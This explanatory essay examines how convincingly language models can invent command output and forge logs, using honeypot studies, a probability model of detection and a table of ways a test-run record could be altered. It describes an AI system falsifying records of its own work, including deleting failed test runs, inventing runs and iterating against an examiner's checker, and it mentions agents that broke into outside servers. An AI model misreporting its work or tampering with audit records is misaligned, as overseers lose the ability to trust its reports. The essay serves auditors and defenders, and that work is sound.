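Security researchers have tested whether a language model can invent command output that people believe. They use honeypots, decoy computers that attract intruders so defenders can watch them. In the newer kind, the model responds to each command with what a real computer might have printed, without the command being run.

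In *LLM in the Shell*, Sladić, Valeros and colleagues (2023) asked twelve security experts to try a simulated Linux shell called shelLM. The testers knew it was fake and had to say whether each command's output gave it away. Three Linux experts then reviewed the same 226 outputs and judged 42 of them wrong, an average of 3.5 per tester. The testers had spotted 41 of these, but they had also objected to 17 of the 184 realistic outputs.

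Some mistakes were crude, such as a syntax error in reply to a valid command. Others were contradictions between system files, which the researchers attribute partly to the model losing track of details as the session grew longer.

A later test had a very different result. For *VelLMes*, Sladić, Valeros and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people in a university security class to break into either a real computer or an improved version of shelLM, steal a secret key, and then say whether the computer was real or fake. Of the 43 people given the fake, 70 per cent called it fake. Of the 46 given the real computer, 65 per cent also called it fake, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.07.

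The researchers had warned everybody that the computer might be a decoy, which probably made them suspicious of ordinary things. Some thought the real computer was fake because the task was too easy or the file names too tempting. People given the fake one sometimes had better reasons, for example that a command worked only some of the time. The 2023 testers had compared each output with what a real computer should print, while the 2025 group gave one verdict on the whole session. The model had also improved in between, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, an examiner should probably trust specific contradictions more than a general feeling that a log looks wrong.

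During five days on the open internet, shelLM answered about 99 per cent of 276 commands correctly. Nearly all the commands came from automated attacks that sent only a few each. The one human visitor typed seven commands and got one wrong answer.

Both versions of shelLM ran on GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. In the 2025 paper's tests, the standard version of GPT-3.5 passed 7 of 12 checks on simulated Linux commands, while GPT-4 passed all 12 when the checks ran as one session. A current model would presumably make far fewer mistakes in the text it invents.

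Some limits don't depend on how good the model is. *Honeypots & LLMs, More Than the Sum of Their Parts?* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on these decoys and lists what a simulation can't supply. The model can write that a download succeeded, but no data crosses the network, no file appears and no program runs. Response times are often wrong too. One system in the review was sometimes unrealistically slow and sometimes unusually fast.

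These decoys are only a partial guide to forged logs. A decoy's task is harder in one way, because it must answer any command at once and can't correct its answers later. A forger can choose which commands appear in a log, revise the text for as long as necessary and then hand over a file that nobody can test with further commands. The forger can also run commands on a copy of the project and use the real output. But a decoy's whole history can be invented, while somebody who alters the record of a real run has to fit the change to real events, some of which other people may have recorded.

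### How much a more careful forger gains

Suppose that a false account contains k details that an examiner can check against the rest of the record, and that the forger gets each one right with probability q. If mistakes are independent, the chance that the account has no contradiction is

q^k

The following numbers are invented:

| Details to get right | Forger right 97% of the time | Forger right 99.9% of the time |
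|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 99.7% |
| 40 | 30% | 96% |
| 400 | Practically zero | 67% |

A careless forger can get away with a small change but not a large one, while a very careful forger can often get away with both. Most of the failures in the student experiments came from careless mistakes, such as forgetting a script or leaving a time that no longer matched another.

An AI system could reduce such mistakes by running an examiner's own software on its forgery, correcting whatever the software flags, and repeating this until it flags nothing. It could also rewrite a whole passage instead of patching single lines. Because it doesn't get tired, the nine or fifteen hours that the students spent would be little obstacle.

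Now suppose there is also an outside record that the forger can't change, and that it covers the false event with probability c. If an examiner compares the two, the chance of escaping detection falls to

q^k (1 − c)

Even a forger who never makes a mistake has at most a 1 − c chance of success. If c is 80 per cent, the careful forger's chance with 40 details falls from 96 to 19 per cent, and if c is 100 per cent, it falls to zero.

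Both effects appeared when Dai and colleagues gave a model the examiner's rules. The model found a gap in the rules, but after the researchers closed it, every attempt at forgery failed because the model couldn't add anything to the second record.

Examiners can use AI too, and they need to find only one real contradiction to expose a forgery. Bridges and colleagues describe Beekeeper, a system that uses a language model to look for signs that a honeypot is fake. Downloads and the use of downloaded files often revealed the decoys. However, a more thorough search also finds more innocent oddities, like the time synchronisation entries on the genuine disk. An AI examiner that reports every oddity could easily do as badly as the people who called a real computer fake.

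The student results are good evidence about people, but nobody appears to have repeated the disk and memory experiments with a current AI model as the forger, so the results are weak evidence about what a capable AI system would overlook.

### Small edits, omissions and invented runs

The work a forger has to do depends a great deal on the type of change. In the invented example, three tests failed, the agent fixed a file, and a second test run passed. A forger could change that record in these ways:

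| Change | What has to fit inside the record | What an outside record might show |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite "3 failed" as "all passed" | The agent's later messages about the failures | The original result |
| Rewrite the last result of the run | Almost nothing | An exit code that indicates failure |
| Leave out the failed test run | Numbering, timing and later mentions of the failures | The missing request and result |
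| Invent the whole run | Every line, though the forger can choose them all | No sign that the run took place |

A capable forger who rewrites something in the middle of a run can also change the agent's later messages to match. But if the provider has a copy of the record, each line changed for consistency is another line that differs from that copy, so a more thorough forgery is easier to expose.

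Deleting something requires the least invention. If a forger deletes the failed test run, the record shows an agent that edited a file and then ran the tests successfully, which is ordinary. Every remaining line is true if the agent never mentioned the failures again. The forger only has to deal with the gap, and honest records have gaps too, such as those left by the July agents' container resets.

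Large omissions are easier to notice than small ones. Two students in the timestamp study considered deleting the computer's whole event log, but decided against it because an empty log would look too suspicious. A forger gains most by removing little, so the omissions that matter are probably also the hardest to notice from the record alone. Greater skill helps less with omissions than with other kinds of tampering, because small omissions are already easy to make.

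A forger's skill matters most when the run is invented. A person would have to write hundreds of lines of believable output and would almost certainly make a mistake. A language model can write them quickly. It can also stage much of the run on a real computer, as six of the students did in the memory experiment, so that most of the details agree because they were actually produced together. The only false part may then be the claim about when the run happened or what it tested. But internal consistency won't help the forger if the provider or a mail server should have records of the run and has none.

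### Which traces remain hard to forge

Many consistency checks on a log catch only careless forgers. These include checks on the order and spacing of timestamps, line numbers, totals, and output format. A contradiction in any of these still counts against the log, but consistency across all of them is only weak evidence that a capable system didn't falsify it.

A forger can produce some traces only by doing real work, such as running tests on data chosen by an auditor's random number, or running the model to get output that will pass a recomputation. These traces protect well against someone who invents results to avoid the work of producing them, but less well against someone who has done the work and wants to hide the results.

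The strongest traces are the ones a forger can't alter or predict, such as a mail server's log, a provider's copy of the model's messages, a timestamp from an outside service, or a random number that hasn't been published yet. The three students who left the email alone understood that they could change the copy on their own computer but not the one on the server.

In their work on scoring resistance to tampering, Vanini and colleagues describe a scale on which evidence is stronger when several independent sources agree, especially if those sources are hard to alter. On this scale, twenty consistent timestamps in a file the forger controls are only slightly stronger evidence than one, and a single matching entry in someone else's log can be stronger evidence than all twenty.

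A more capable system may also be able to break into outside servers, as the July agents did at Hugging Face. An outside record is therefore only as trustworthy as the server that holds it is secure, and an agent skilled enough to forge a perfect log may also be able to attack the server with the second copy.
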